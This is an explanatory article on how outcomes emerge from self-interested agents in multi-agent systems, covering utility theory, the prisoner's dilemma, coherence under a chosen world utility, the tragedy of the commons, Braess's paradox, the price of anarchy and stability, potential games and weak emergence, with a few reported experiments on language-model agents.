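# How system behaviour emerges from self-interested agents, and how to design for coherence

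## Self-interested agents, system goals and the meaning of coherence

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, called agents, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Examples include drivers on a road network, bidders in an auction, and a group of programs in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Usually somebody wants the system as a whole to achieve something. A road authority, for example, wants traffic to flow, while each driver wants to get home.

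Researchers study how a system's behaviour arises from the choices of agents with their own goals, and how a designer can make the system serve a purpose without making every decision for the agents. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) describes the aim as having agents each pursue individual goals while coordinating to achieve the system's overall goals. Technology companies have proposed protocols, such as MCP and A2A, for connecting AI agents to tools and to one another. In Sifakis's view, these protocols let agents communicate but don't specify what they should communicate or why they would choose to do so.

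### Agents and their utilities

Theorists describe what an agent is trying to achieve with a private utility, a function that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) sets out the theorem behind this approach, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944. If an agent can rank all outcomes, and all lotteries over outcomes, in a way that meets six conditions, then its choices always maximise the expected value of some utility function. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Multiplying the utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, gives another function that describes the same preferences.

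A self-interested agent acts to raise its own private utility. According to Leyton-Brown's lecture slides, *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, such agents need not want to harm others or care only about what benefits themselves. Each has its own description of the states of the world it likes, and acts on it. A charity that spends all its money on famine relief is self-interested in this sense, and so is a software assistant that books meetings and considers only its owner's calendar.

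An assistant that is completely loyal pursues its owner's interests, but its loyalty does not resolve conflicts between owners. Suppose two hundred such assistants, each with a different owner, compete for the same ten meeting rooms. Each will try to reserve the best room early, and perhaps hold a spare in case plans change. The rooms will fill up with bookings nobody uses, just as they would if two hundred greedy people were booking them.

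### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of such conflicts. In its simplest form, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that depends on what everyone does. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

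| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The original story concerns two suspects under interrogation, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a version about computer networks. Two people share a connection. Each can run software that slows down when the line is congested (cooperation) or a defective version that never slows down (defection). If both slow down, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If neither does, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one does, that user has a delay of 4 milliseconds and the other has none. Any four payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma.

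If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and the column player can reason in the same way. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that letting rational players talk beforehand does not change this result. Repeating the game may change it if the number of rounds is infinite or uncertain.

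A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In this table, the only one is mutual defection, where a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Other games have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a road without traffic rules are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Mutual cooperation is Pareto efficient. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are too, because any change would leave the defector, who gets 5, worse off. The players' reasoning therefore leads them to the only outcome that is inefficient, mutual defection, which is inefficient because both would do better if both cooperated.

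The cause is an externality, an effect of one agent's choice on others that does not enter that agent's private utility. When the column player cooperates, the row player gains 2 by defecting and lowers the column player's payoff by 3. When the column player defects, the row player gains 1 by defecting and lowers the column player's payoff by 4. The loss exceeds the gain in both cases, but the row player's utility includes only the gain. A situation with any number of players is a social dilemma if each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

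### World utility and coherence

The payoffs in the table show only how well each player does. To judge how well the pair does, somebody has to supply a function that scores the whole system. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call this function the world utility, usually written G, and stress that it comes from outside the system. A national economy, for instance, has no world utility of its own. One observer may define it as gross domestic product averaged over time, and another may prefer something else.

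The sum of everyone's private utilities is not a neutral choice of G, because it depends on how each agent's utility is scaled. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the sum is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for each lopsided outcome and 2 for mutual defection. Multiplying all the row player's payoffs by ten leaves that player's preferences unchanged, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and does not move the equilibrium. But the sum for mutual cooperation becomes 33, while the sum for the outcome in which the row player exploits the column player becomes 50. The players' preferences do not determine which scale is right, so the designer has to choose one.

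Coherence is how well the agents' joint behaviour scores on a stated world utility. The idea goes back to Alan Bond and Les Gasser, who edited a collection of readings on distributed AI in 1988. *Working Together*, a set of slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, uses their wording and defines coherence as how well a system "behaves as a unit along some dimension of evaluation". The slides mention solution quality and efficient use of resources as possible dimensions. A system may do well on one and badly on the other.

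Not all older papers use "coherence" in this sense. Durfee's *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* calls a group coherent if its agents want to work together, and competent if they know how to work together well. Bond and Gasser's sense is more useful for judging a system, because an observer can score results without knowing the agents' motives.

Every system is coherent under some G, which is an obvious objection to a definition that depends on G. Wolpert and Tumer concede this, noting that an arrangement which raises one world utility will lower others, such as, trivially, the negative of the first. The objection is correct, and it is a good reason to state G before looking at the behaviour. Once G is fixed, whether a system performs well under it is a question of fact.

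Coherence is easy to confuse with four other properties. The closest is coordination, which concerns how well the agents' actions fit together. According to the same slides, agents in a perfectly coordinated system do not get in each other's way. Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities*, report that the field has no agreed definition of coordination, partly because some researchers take the viewpoint of a single agent adapting to others, while others take that of a designer setting rules for everyone. From either viewpoint, perfectly coordinated actions may still produce an outcome that ranks low under G.

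Cooperation is choosing an action that serves others or a joint aim, as in the table's first row. *Cooperation as Black Box* (2025) argues that work on multi-agent systems still confuses cooperation with coordination, and that the same behaviour can look like either one, depending on how the observer frames it. The paper refers to Valentino Braitenberg's thought experiment, in which onlookers see complicated intentions in small vehicles that follow very simple rules. Measuring coherence avoids some of this difficulty, since G can be calculated from what the vehicles do without interpreting their apparent intentions.

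A Pareto efficient outcome can still fall short of the designer's goal. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with an ordinary rising-price auction. Suppose that one bidder values a painting at 100 and the other at 60. The bidding stops just above 60 and the first bidder gets the painting. This is efficient, because no further trade could benefit both sides. But if the designer held the auction to raise money, it raised almost 40 less than the winner would have paid. Markets in general usually have infinitely many Pareto efficient outcomes, and the agents' utilities and initial possessions determine which one the market reaches. Since G plays no part in that selection, there is no reason to expect the market to reach the outcome that maximises G.

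Finally, a system can be orderly and still serve its goal, G, poorly. Two players who defect in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma produce a regular, stable pattern, but it is the worst one available if G is the sum of the original payoffs. Disorder can also be useful, since people searching a large field for a lost key will probably find it sooner if they scatter than if they walk in single file.

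### The price cartel

A price cartel shows how much depends on the choice of G. Suppose the two players are the only sellers of some product. Cooperating means keeping to an agreed high price, defecting means undercutting it, and the payoffs are profits. Left alone, the sellers undercut each other and earn 1 each. So they meet in private, fix the price, check each other's invoices and earn 3 each. They have overcome their social dilemma, and their actions fit together perfectly.

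The payoff table leaves out the buyers, who are not players in this game. The next table adds them, with invented figures for their gains from buying. Buyers gain most when prices are low. The total gain is also highest then, because some people who would buy at the low price buy nothing at the high one.

| Outcome | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the high price | 6 | 1 | 7 |
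| One undercuts | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Both undercut | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Whether the cartel is coherent depends on the choice of G. The outcome is as coherent as possible if G is the sellers' joint profit, but as incoherent as possible if G is the buyers' gain or the total of the two, even though the sellers behave the same way in each case.

The example also shows a limit of the definition of a social dilemma. "All do better if all cooperate" refers only to the players, whose cooperation may harm people outside the game, as when the cartel imposes an externality on buyers. Wolpert and Tumer cite antitrust regulation as a real attempt to raise world utility by changing the rewards that agents receive. Applied to the cartel, such regulation deliberately keeps the sellers in their dilemma.

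### The end of the benevolence assumption

The first researchers to build systems of many artificial agents did not have to deal with conflicts of this kind. Their field, then called distributed AI, took shape in the 1980s, and its typical system was a set of programs working on one problem. *Coherent Cooperation Among Communicating Problem Solvers* (Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, 1987) studied agents with interacting tasks and no controller above them. Although these agents shared a goal, coherence was difficult to achieve because each agent saw only part of the overall task and could exchange only limited information with the others.

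This was the benevolence assumption. According to *Working Together*, whoever owns the whole system can design its agents to help each other whenever asked, which greatly simplifies the design task. Mohamed and Huhns found two definitions of a benevolent agent in the literature. Some researchers mean an agent that accepts every request for help, while others mean agents whose goals are the same or at least do not conflict. An agent can fit the second definition but not the first, because it may have good reason to refuse a request if its current task serves the group's goal better.

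The second definition comes from the researchers who set out to drop the assumption. In *Early Research in Multiagent Systems at Hebrew University*, Rosenschein recounts that "Deals Among Rational Agents", his 1985 paper with Michael Genesereth, extended distributed AI to self-interested agents and used game theory to analyse them. The same work introduced the term "benevolent agents" for the components of earlier systems. From 1989, Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin brought in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules and payments that lead self-interested agents to a desired result. Their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) brought together nine years of articles on conventions for automated negotiation. Rosenschein is describing his own work when he claims to have been first, but Mohamed and Huhns also trace the benevolent agent assumption to the 1985 paper.

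The practical reason for the change was that systems became open. Billhardt and colleagues explain that different designers now build the agents, which represent different interests and join and leave at times unknown when the system is designed. No one has full control, so no one can guarantee that the agents will be benevolent. In their own applications, a coordinator can assign ambulances because the fleet is largely closed, but has to influence taxi drivers with incentives because they make their own choices.

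Some research continued to assume benevolence. Durfee, writing when self-interested agents were already well known, takes for granted that agents want to work together, but lists several possible reasons. Designers may have built the agents to do so, the agents may be self-interested but receive payoffs only through collective effort, or some form of "social engineering" may have made individualism unattractive. In the last two cases, a designer has produced the willingness to work together, which raises the question of how to do so.

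### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Wolpert and Tumer distinguish two problems. The forward problem is to determine what behaviour a given set of agents and rules will produce, and the inverse problem is to find agents and rules that will produce a desired behaviour. The forward problem is easy for the prisoner's dilemma, where rational players who meet once will both defect. It can be very hard in larger systems because of emergence, in which interactions between agents produce system behaviour that is not in any single agent's specification.

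The inverse problem usually has more than one answer. Suppose the designer of the prisoner's dilemma wants both players to cooperate. One option is to fine every defector 3. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Both players therefore cooperate, and nobody pays the fine. Another option is to rebuild the agents so that each values the sum of the original payoffs. Cooperating then yields 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. Both changes lead to the same outcome, but the fine requires someone who can detect defection and collect money, while rebuilding the agents requires access to their internal workings.

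Wolpert and Tumer claim that essentially all the sciences of naturally occurring distributed systems have concentrated on the forward problem. This is a little too sweeping, since mechanism design, which their own survey discusses, starts from a desired result, although economists normally have to take people's preferences as they find them. The claim fits population biology and ecology better. Those fields have described the dynamics of many systems, but the descriptions are of little use to a designer unless the desired behaviour happens to be close to one already described. Wolpert and Tumer hope that work on the inverse problem will also improve understanding of natural systems, and they cite the steam engine, whose design led to thermodynamics, as a precedent.

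Their own version of the problem concerns large systems of learning programs with little or no central control. The designer is given G and must choose a private utility for every agent. They observe that this designer has more freedom than an antitrust regulator, who can only add incentives to the desires people already have, because the "psychology" of a program is open to design from the start. That freedom depends on owning the programs. If the system admits other people's agents, the designer, like the regulator, can change only the agents' circumstances and not their goals.

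## When individual choices add up to a poor result

In the prisoner's dilemma, an externality leads both players to a result that neither wants. A system can also reach a poor equilibrium because its agents fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria, or because some agents know things that others don't. A designer has to tell these causes apart because they need different fixes. Talking beforehand doesn't help the players in a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be enough for agents who only need to pick the same plan. In the examples below, unless stated otherwise, G is the agents' total gain, or the negative of their total cost, with all amounts in money or time so that they can be added.

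### Externalities and the tragedy of the commons

Nine herders share a pasture, and the more animals graze there, the less each one is worth. With X animals in total, each is worth 90 − X. If every herder keeps five, the 45 animals are worth 45 each, and their total value of 2,025 is the highest possible.

Suppose one herder considers adding a sixth animal. Six animals worth 44 each come to 264, compared with 225 before, so the herder gains 39. But each of the other herders' 40 animals loses 1 in value, so they lose 40 between them, which the herder has no reason to count. The other herders reason the same way, and they have no reason to stop until each keeps nine animals. The 81 animals are then worth 9 each, and adding a tenth would lower its owner's income from 81 to 80. The total value has fallen to 729.

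This is called the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. The loss grows with the number of herders. If 89 herders share the pasture, they are in equilibrium with one animal each. Every animal is then worth 1, so the pasture yields a total of 89.

Software agents can also share a commons. Du (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, gives the example of an online service that accepts a limited number of requests and is used by many AI assistants, each working for a different user. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites the earlier GovSim experiments, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource.

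### Several equilibria

Suppose two programs each have a file to send over one of two identical links. A program finishes in 1 second if it has a link to itself and in 2 seconds if both use the same link. Their interests don't conflict, because both finish sooner on separate links. There are two equilibria in which they use separate links, and each program does equally well in either.

If they can't communicate, though, neither knows which link to take. Suppose each picks at random. Since the other program is equally likely to be on either link, neither choice is better, so choosing at random is also an equilibrium. The programs collide half the time, and the average finishing time is 1.5 seconds when it could be 1. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) analyses this game and larger versions with as many programs as links. With random choices, the expected load on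 the busiest link grows without limit as the number of programs and links increases, even though each program could have its own link.

Agents may also settle on a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, describes users who want to connect the same two points and divide the cost of a line equally among those who use it. Suppose ten users have a choice of two lines, one costing 1 and the other 10. If all ten are on the expensive line, each pays 1. A user who moves alone to the cheap line pays its full cost, also 1, and gains nothing. If they all moved, each would pay 0.1. There is an externality here too, since the first user to move would lower the bill for the next. But a single announcement could move everyone, and afterwards nobody would want to go back, whereas the herders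 would go back to nine animals each as soon as they could.

### Private information

Half the used cars in a town are good and half are bad, and only the owners know which are which. A good car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer. A bad one is worth 2 to its owner and 3 to a buyer. Every car should be sold, because a buyer always values it more than its owner does. But a buyer who can't tell the cars apart will pay at most 6.5 for one picked at random, the average of 10 and 3, and no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers can work this out, so they expect to find only bad cars for sale and offer no more than 3. The good cars go unsold, and the town misses out on a gain of 2 for each.

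Asking the owners doesn't help here, since those with bad cars will call them good. George Akerlof analysed a market of this kind in 1970 and shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in economics for work on markets where one side knows more than the other. The standard term for what an agent privately knows is its type. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) makes types part of the general problem of designing rules. The manager of the ten meeting rooms described earlier has this problem. To give the best room to the most urgent meeting, the manager has to ask the assistants, and every assistant has a reason to report that its own meeting is urgent.

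### Pigou's two roads

Traffic is the standard setting for measuring how much selfish choices worsen the overall result, and the simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do.

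The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster unless everyone uses it. So every driver takes it, and everyone spends 1 hour driving.

Now suppose that an authority could assign drivers to roads. If it sends a fraction x along the narrow road, they spend x hours each, and the remaining 1 − x spend 1 hour each. The average travel time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1.

The average travel time is lowest where its slope, 2x − 1, is zero, which is at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. Selfish routing gives an average of one hour, so the ratio of the selfish average to the best one is 4/3.

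No driver is worse off under the best split than under selfish routing, but the best split doesn't last because each driver on the wide road can save half an hour by switching. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, trace the difference to the delay that drivers cause others and leave out of their decisions. One more driver on the narrow road spends x hours on it and adds x hours to the combined travel time of the fraction x already there, so total travel time on that road rises by 2x. Drivers compare only their own x hours with the 1 hour on the wide road, so they keep switching until x reaches 1. A suitable toll would make them compare 2x with 1, and they would stop switching when x reached one half.

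### Braess's paradox

The roads in Pigou's example are fixed, but in 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that building a road can make everyone slower. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is an English translation of his paper. His figures can be read as thousands of cars for traffic and minutes for time.

Drivers go from A to Z through either B or C. The roads A–B and C–Z are short but congest easily, and take 10 minutes per thousand cars. The roads B–Z and A–C are long, and take 50 minutes plus 1 minute per thousand cars. With 6,000 cars, half go each way, and everyone takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

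Then the authority builds a road from B to C, which takes 10 minutes plus 1 for every thousand cars. The first driver to try the route A–B–C–Z needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes. Others follow until 2,000 cars are on each of the three routes. Each short road then carries 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes. Each old route takes 40 + 52 = 92 minutes, and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Everyone is 9 minutes slower than before, and no driver can do better by changing route.

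The effect depends on how much traffic there is:

| Cars | Minutes without the new road | Minutes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 61 | 52 |
| 6,000 | 83 | 92 |
| 20,000 | 160 | 160 |

When traffic is light, everyone uses the new road and gains from it. In very heavy traffic, the short roads are so slow that nobody wants to use both, so the new road stays empty. A planner who tested the road in light traffic would conclude that it worked.

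The result is surprising but involves no contradiction. *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a short web page about it, attributes the surprise to a failure to distinguish an equilibrium from an optimum. A new road can't make the best possible traffic pattern worse, because an authority could leave the road empty, but it can change which pattern is an equilibrium. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) cites a theorem by Igal Milchtaich that two-way networks between two points are immune to the paradox if they are series-parallel, meaning they can be built just by joining pieces end to end or side by side. All other two-way networks between two points allow the paradox for some choice of delays. Braess's network is not series-parallel because of its cross-link from B to C.

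The effect also occurs in systems without drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device by Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz in which a weight hangs from two springs, one below the other, joined by a taut string, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise, because the springs then hang side by side and each carries only half the load.

### The price of anarchy

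The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. It is 1 if selfish behaviour does no harm, and 4/3 in Pigou's network. In the computer-network version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the total delay is 6 milliseconds if both users defect and 2 if both cooperate, it is 3. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999 under the name "coordination ratio". They wanted to know what a system loses through lack of coordination, much as computer scientists already measured what an algorithm loses when it lacks information or computing power.

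Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any road network with linear delays, regardless of its size or the number of starting points and destinations. A linear delay has the form ax + b, with a and b at least zero. The result assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Pigou's two-road example already reaches 4/3, so larger networks with linear delays cannot have a higher price of anarchy.

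The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the network. On a road with traffic x and delay ax + b, one more driver adds 2ax + b to the total delay, including the delay to others. If the equilibrium traffic is halved on every road, one more driver adds 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b, which is the delay each driver had on that road at equilibrium. At equilibrium, all routes in use between the same two places had equal delays, and no unused route was faster. So in the halved traffic, one more driver adds the same amount to the total delay on every route in use between those places, and at least as much on any unused route. Moving a driver to another route would not reduce the total delay, so the halved traffic is the best way to route half the drivers.

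If C is the total delay at equilibrium, the halved traffic has a total delay of at least C/4, because each road has half as many drivers and each driver's delay is at least half of what it was. Bringing back the other half of the drivers adds at least C/2. Each of them adds at least the equilibrium delay, because the delay an extra driver adds, including delay to others, only rises as the network fills. Any routing of all the drivers therefore has a total delay of at least 3C/4, so C is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. Both bounds are exact in Pigou's network, where the half of the drivers on the narrow road have a total delay of 1/4 and the half on the wide road have a total delay of 1/2.

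The theorem also limits how severe Braess's paradox can be. If all traffic runs between the same two points and delays are linear, closing roads can't shorten the journey by more than a quarter. In Braess's own example, closing the new road shortens it by about a tenth.

The 4/3 bound depends on delays being linear in traffic. Suppose the narrow road in Pigou's network takes x¹⁰ hours, so it is very fast until nearly full. Selfish drivers will still all take it and spend an hour. The best arrangement sends 79 per cent of drivers along it, in under six minutes, and the average over all drivers is 17 minutes. The ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Delays on real roads and computer networks often rise this steeply near capacity, so the ratio there can exceed 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a weaker guarantee for any delay that never falls as traffic grows.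 Under selfish routing, total travel time is no more than it would be under the best routing of twice as much traffic.

If there are finitely many agents of equal size and each must send its whole load along one route, the worst ratio for linear delays rises from 4/3 to 5/2.

### What the ratio leaves out

The price of anarchy, like coherence, depends on the choice of G. Braess scored a traffic pattern by its slowest journey, and asked whether one can require somebody to accept a long drive in order to lower the average. By his measure, selfish routing in Pigou's network is already optimal, since somebody takes an hour under every split. The ratio also depends on how much of the journey is counted. If every driver has another hour to go after reaching the city, the average journey time in Pigou's network becomes 2 hours under selfish routing and 7/4 hours under the best split. The ratio drops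 from 4/3 to 8/7, although the drivers waste as much time as before.

The measure uses only the worst equilibrium. This makes no difference in Roughgarden and Tardos's networks, where all equilibria have the same total cost, but it matters when the costs differ. In the ten-user example, the worst equilibrium has ten times the total cost of the best.

The worst equilibria may also be easy to disturb. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, studied games in which a finite number of agents share resources, with or without tolls. In the games that reach the worst possible ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the best arrangement. If agents strongly prefer their equilibrium choices, the equilibrium must be fairly efficient. Hill and colleagues infer that agents need little incentive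 to leave a very bad equilibrium.

Pigou's network, with its negligible drivers, has the same property, but it also shows a limit of that inference. It is easy to get drivers to leave the bad equilibrium, but much harder to keep them in the good arrangement. When everyone is on the narrow road, any one driver could take the wide road and lose nothing. Once half have moved, the narrow road is 30 minutes faster, and all those who moved want to return.

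Real drivers don't switch roads to save a few seconds, and this tolerance can have a surprisingly large effect on travel times. Cheng and Jiang consider ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. At equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road in every copy, and the trip takes 10 hours. If the drivers instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the wide road in a different copy, the trip takes 9.1 hours, while the fastest route takes 9. Drivers who accept a route about 1 per cent slower than the fastest thus get home 9 per cent sooner than at equilibrium. A navigation app could therefore shorten trips considerably by asking drivers to accept slightly slower routes, but it could also lengthen them. Cheng and Jiang proved that, with linear delays, a tolerance of 1 per cent can raise or lower total travel time by roughly 10 per cent.

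The price of anarchy also assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou conceded that this is "not trivial" without coordination. When agents have information about only some of the others, there may be no equilibrium unless some agents choose at random. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) suggests that studying the long-run results of learning may then be more relevant.

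Experiments with language-model agents give more reason for caution. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had such agents repeatedly play a routing game on a Braess network, following an experiment in which human players had approached the equilibrium. How close the agents came depended on how the prompt described earlier rounds. They came closest when it gave a summary instead of a full transcript, showed how much better they could have done, and included little information about the others' choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that had all received the same warning crowded onto one road even though they would have done better by switching. In experiments with 480 participants, all-human groups stayed close to an even split. A price of anarchy calculated for such a road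 would describe the people much better than the agents.

### The price of stability

The price of stability is the total cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For the ten users, the price of anarchy is 10, but the price of stability is 1 because sharing the cheap line is both an equilibrium and the best arrangement. Anshelevich and colleagues argue that the best equilibrium is the right one to consider when somebody can propose a plan, for example when a network protocol suggests a route to each user, who can only accept it or defect. The price of anarchy suits cases where nobody can propose a plan.

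Even the best equilibrium may cost more than the best overall arrangement. Suppose three users can split the cost of a shared line equally, or use private lines that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The shared line costs slightly more than 1 in total, so sharing is cheapest overall. But each user's share is slightly more than 1/3, so the user with the cheapest private line leaves. The other two would now pay slightly more than 1/2 each, so the user whose private line costs 1/2 leaves too. The last user would then pay slightly more than 1, and also switches to a private line. The only equilibrium therefore costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83.

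Anshelevich and colleagues proved that this pattern is the worst case. With k users who divide costs equally, the price of stability is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. For a hundred users, that limit is about 5.2, while the price of anarchy can be 100. The difference is roughly how much a good proposal can help. Finding one is difficult because deciding whether an equilibrium below a given cost exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

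### Markets and the first welfare theorem

Self-interest sometimes produces a good whole without any proposal. The best-known result of this kind is the first welfare theorem of economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in the early 1950s. It concerns a market in equilibrium, where everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford and supply equals demand. The theorem states that the outcome is Pareto efficient under these conditions:

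- Everyone takes prices as given, so nobody is large enough to influence them.
- Everything that affects anyone's welfare has a market and a price.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- Everyone would always prefer a little more of something.

The proof is short for people who trade goods they already own. Suppose some other way of dividing the goods made one person better off and nobody worse off. At the market prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than they can afford, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they have to spend, because otherwise they could have afforded something slightly better than what they chose. Together, the new bundles cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth, so there aren't enough goods to provide them.

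In most of the failures above, one of the theorem's conditions doesn't hold. Space on Pigou's narrow road and grass on the pasture have no price, the buyers of used cars don't know what they are getting, and a price cartel does not take prices as given. Where the conditions hold, the theorem is a strong result, because each agent needs to know only its own preferences and the prices. But it guarantees only Pareto efficiency, which may be far from the designer's G, and it doesn't show that prices will reach equilibrium.

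### Potential games

In some games, agents who keep improving their own position always reach an equilibrium. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, identified the most important class of these games, now called congestion games. Each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and how well each resource serves an agent depends only on how many agents use it. Rosenthal showed that such a game always has an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random.

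The argument uses a number called the potential. Each road with n users contributes the sum of the delays it would have with one user, with two, and so on up to n, and the potential is the total over all roads. When a driver leaves a road with n users, the potential falls by the delay with n users, which is the delay that driver had. When the driver joins another road, the potential rises by the delay there with the driver included. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own travel time. Every switch that shortens the driver's own trip lowers the potential, and since there are only finitely many ways to arrange the drivers, these switches must eventually stop. At that point no driver can gain by switching, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

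A small version of Pigou's network has four drivers. The narrow road takes 15 minutes times the number of drivers on it, and the wide road takes 65 minutes.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Potential | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | 175 | 190 |
| 3 | 155 | 200 |
| 4 | 150 | 240 |

The third driver to move to the narrow road saves 20 minutes and the fourth saves 5, and the potential falls by the same amounts. But total travel time is lowest with two drivers on the narrow road and rises with each one after that. The drivers act as if they were jointly minimising the potential, though none of them knows about it. Whether that is good for the system depends on how closely the potential follows G.

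Sometimes the potential follows G perfectly. If delays are purely proportional to traffic, with no fixed part, and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, the potential is exactly half the total travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos note that selfish routing is then optimal, because the same traffic pattern minimises both. In the cost-sharing game, the potential is always between the total cost and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the total cost. Anshelevich and colleagues use this to get their bound. They start from the cheapest arrangement and let users make selfish improvements until no one can improve further. The potential can only fall along the way, so the final cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the cheapest.

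Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley extended the idea to every game that has such a function, and called these potential games. As Milchtaich explains, they have the finite improvement property, which means that any series of moves in which one agent at a time makes itself better off must end. If the moves continue until no agent can improve by moving alone, the agents have reached an equilibrium. That equilibrium can still be a poor result for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, which is also a potential game.

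Agents may also take a very long time to settle. In the cost-sharing game, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of users. If users have different weights and pay in proportion to them, the game no longer has a potential. The agents must also move one at a time. If two programs share one of two identical links, each would gain by switching alone, but if both switch at the same moment, they end up sharing the other link and can keep switching together forever.

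## Emergence and the limits of prediction

When two programs keep switching links at the same time, their collisions are emergent. The collisions come only from the programs' interaction, since neither program contains an instruction to collide.

In this broad sense, emergence is common. Heylighen, Cilliers and Gershenson point out in *Complexity and Philosophy* that a car's maximum speed is emergent but its weight is not, because its weight is the sum of its parts' weights. Yet engineers can calculate a car's maximum speed before they build it. Designers have more to fear from behaviour that nobody can calculate in advance, and a narrower definition is useful for describing it.

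### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system of small parts whose states change over time according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and looking at the result. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later comes in from outside, including chance events.

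Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Anyone can work out where it will be after a million steps without simulating them, so its path is not weakly emergent. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. The only known way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps, apart from the gliders still flying away.

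Bedau's condition concerns which derivations exist, not what people know. A being that could calculate at unlimited speed would still have to go through the steps. This makes the definition exact but hard to apply, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there is none. Berenstain objects in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the need for simulation is not enough, and adds that the system's large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a complete record captures them.

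In weak emergence, the parts and their interactions cause everything the system does. Some philosophers defend strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in current science, and none of the cases below requires it.

### Surprise and self-organisation

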